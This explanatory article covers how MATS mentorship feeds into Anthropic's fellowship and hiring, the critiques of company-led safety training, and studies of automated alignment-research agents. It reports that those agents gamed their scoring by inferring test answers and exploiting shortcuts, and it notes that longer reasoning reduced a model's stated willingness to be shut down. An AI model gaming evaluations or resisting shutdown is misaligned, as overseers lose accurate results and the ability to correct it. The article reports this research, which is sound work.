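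## How the mentorship connects to Anthropic's fellowships and hiring

Ryd's paper came out months after the summer program ended. Scholars who need more time can apply for the MATS extension. Some also join the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's own four-month research fellowship, and Anthropic names Benton as a potential mentor there too. Several MATS alumni now work at Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't tie Benton to any particular hire.

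### From MATS to an Anthropic fellowship

According to MATS, scholars in Benton's stream frequently get funding and mentorship after the program to finish their projects, which usually end in a paper with the scholar as first or joint first author. MATS also says that people from the stream often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. It gives no numbers for either claim.

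In December 2024, Anthropic announced its own fellowship, a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work with its researchers for six months from March 2025 without becoming employees. Anthropic had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and wanted to do more. One project it cited, under an earlier title, came from Benton's work with MATS scholars. It was the study of attacks on image-reading models that he wrote with Dan Valentine, James Chua and others.

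The program is now far larger, and Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. According to a notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, the round that starts in January 2027 has separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. MATS pays less than half as much in cash, but also covers living costs such as housing. For some applicants, the visa rules will matter more than the money, because Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. MATS offered immigration support for its Berkeley office in autumn 2026.

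Anthropic named fifteen potential mentors for its 2026 fellows, and nine of them, including Benton, were also in the MATS megastream. The fellowship and MATS both begin with researchers pitching projects to the newcomers.

MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program also share participants. MATS lists Andy Arditi as a scholar on the paper about getting models to admit to reward hacks, and by July 2025 Arditi was an Anthropic Fellow. One paper gives the affiliation "Anthropic Fellows Program (via MATS)", which suggests that some people enter the fellowship through MATS. Ryd's sandbagging paper has been described both as MATS work and as an Anthropic Fellows paper. Because both programs can count the same person or paper as a success, adding their totals would count some people and papers twice.

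### Benton's work with Anthropic Fellows

As a fellow, Arditi worked on *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which introduces tasks on which models do worse when they think for longer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Reasoning models use more of it when they write a longer chain of thought, and developers rely on this to get better answers.

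The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning on four kinds of task: counting objects amid irrelevant details, making predictions from data with misleading features, solving deduction puzzles with many constraints, and answering questions related to AI risk. In one counting problem, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel. How many fruits do you have? The answer is two, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 answered it less accurately the longer they reasoned. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes reached a simpler conclusion and then went back to the irrelevant details.

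Longer reasoning also reduced the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off, from 60% to 47%. What the model writes about itself may be a poor guide to what it would do, and most models' answers on the safety tasks stayed stable. Still, a developer who tests a model only with short reasoning could miss a change like this one.

Gema and colleagues credit the work to the Fellows Program and don't mention MATS. Six of the fourteen authors were fellows. Benton was one of three authors on Anthropic's staff, which is consistent with a mentoring role but doesn't prove he had one.

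### Where MATS alumni went

Dan Valentine attended MATS in summer 2023 and is now a researcher at Anthropic. In a testimonial on his MATS website profile, he credits "Ethan", almost certainly Ethan Perez, with advice on research direction, access to models and computing, and introductions to future collaborators. He doesn't mention Benton.

Sara Price worked in machine learning before attending MATS as a scholar in 2024. By December 2025 she was working at Anthropic and mentoring in the same stream as Benton.

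MATS lists Jiaxin Wen as its scholar on a summer 2024 study of training with human feedback, which found that the training made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers better. In April 2026 Wen and Benton, with others, published a study of AI agents that do alignment research. Part of the work was done in the Fellows Program, though it isn't clear which of the researchers were fellows.

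These are a few publicly known careers, and they don't show where the four scholars MATS listed under Benton in summer 2025 went next. The programs' broader totals are self-reported. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. In an earlier posting, it reported that over 40% had received full-time offers. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a decline, because some people turn down offers and the two figures cover different cohorts.

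In mid-2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Because of the cutoff, the 80% excludes all four of Benton's listed scholars. In an earlier call for applications, MATS said that more than 200 alumni were at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but it gave no separate number for Anthropic.

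Alumni surveys tend to overstate a program's success. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025, which drew 123 replies, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. It is unclear whether the 80% figure is based on that survey.

The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that scholars rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and that 38% called it the most valuable part of MATS. But MATS collected those ratings more than a year before it first named Benton as a mentor, so they don't measure Benton's mentorship.

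### The dispute over company-led training

Valentine's testimonial covers most of the reasons for this kind of training. A newcomer gets an experienced supervisor, more computing power than most individuals could afford, and introductions to possible future colleagues. Anthropic argues that many capable engineers and researchers want to work on AI safety but don't know how to move into it.

MATS seems to bring in some people who would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. When it asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have been doing without the program, 21% chose a job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment, and 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor. Scholars could pick more than one answer, and they were guessing at what they would have done.

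Critics object that a company that trains the field's newcomers also gets to choose what they study. Anthropic says openly that fellows work on questions that fit its research priorities and choose among projects its researchers pitch. A scholar who would rather spend three months thinking about how intelligence works may struggle to find a mentor or worry about finishing with nothing to show an employer.

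They also object to where people end up working. Companies building the most advanced AI can pay more than nonprofits and governments, so a program that leads to jobs at those companies may draw talent away from the groups best placed to criticize them. Safety research can also make models more useful, and so help a company build and sell more powerful ones.

MATS had responded to related criticisms by May 2023, in a post by Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director. MATS accepted that three concerns were "real and important": that such programs might train more people than there are jobs for, contribute to work on AI capabilities, and dilute the field with newcomers who defer too readily to others. Kidd answered the concern about jobs by pointing to alumni whose projects were attracting funding and hiring people.

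Kidd's argument about capabilities rests on how few people work on safety. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, and a program sends 20 people to the first group and 100 to the second. The program enlarges the first group by 0.1% and the second by 10%. That looks like a good trade unless the 20 do a great deal of harm or much of the 100's work also helps capabilities.

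A safety researcher at Anthropic counts toward the 80% in MATS's employment figures, but a critic might count the same person as a loss. Whether the hire helped depends on what the person would have done otherwise and what the work is used for, which the percentages don't measure.

The complaint about the agenda is easier to support, since Anthropic states its priorities and supplies the projects. Publication helps somewhat, because fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces that let outsiders check their work, and some of the published work is unflattering to Anthropic, including the study in which Claude's reasoning led to worse answers. But publication doesn't address questions that nobody at the company thinks to propose.

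### AI agents that run the experiments

The April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, raises a different question about this kind of training because it automates much of what the stream has looked for in applicants. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Benton is the third of the five authors, followed by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike. The strong model was a base model that had yet to learn the task, unlike the sandbagging model in Ryd's project, which also used weak supervision.

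In the main task, a model reads two replies to a user and predicts which one people would prefer. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The measure was the share of the gap between them that training closed:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

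Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 an hour.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's answers is to be right by combining the teacher's confidence with the strong model's preference before training. It then trains the student on these estimates and uses the student to improve them. Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

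Some guidance helped the agents, but a lot of it made them do worse. When each agent had a different, loosely described starting point, the group explored more ideas and made faster progress. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar approaches. A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing held them back because it led them to run full experiments before trying smaller ones.

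The agents' score of 0.97 and the two researchers' 0.23 were not achieved under equal conditions. The researchers were tuning known methods, and even at ten hours a day they would have worked 140 hours in total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever raised the score, including lucky runs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The winning method therefore needs to be tested on something new.

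They ran such a test by applying two of the methods to math and coding tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result on coding. The other scored 0.75 on math and made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, produced no improvement distinguishable from chance. In its summary, Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective one, but according to the full account it was the one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would work at that scale.

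The agents also cheated. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some inferred test answers from changes in their score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. The agents kept finding new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

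In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up without Benton, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which partly addressed the doubts about larger models. They had agents work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

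When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, it closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%.

People did worse than the agents, but they had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

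Benton's stream sought people who could run many experiments quickly, and agents can already do much of this for tasks with a clear score. An agent costs $22 an hour including computing, compared with about $96 an hour for a fellow's stipend alone, though an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Anthropic suggests that enough cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. MATS now tests applicants for this.

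People still had to choose the problem, build a test that was hard to cheat on, and notice when the agents cheated anyway. Anthropic expects this kind of evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. That would favor scholars who are good at spotting why an impressive result might be wrong.

Recruitment has been slower to change. The stream's request for fast experimenters predates the study, but Anthropic still puts the ability to execute research well ahead of credentials in its latest call for fellows. That emphasis may be worth keeping even if agents are faster, because running experiments also teaches many newcomers to tell a real result from a false one. A mentor who hands that work to agents will need another way to teach that skill.
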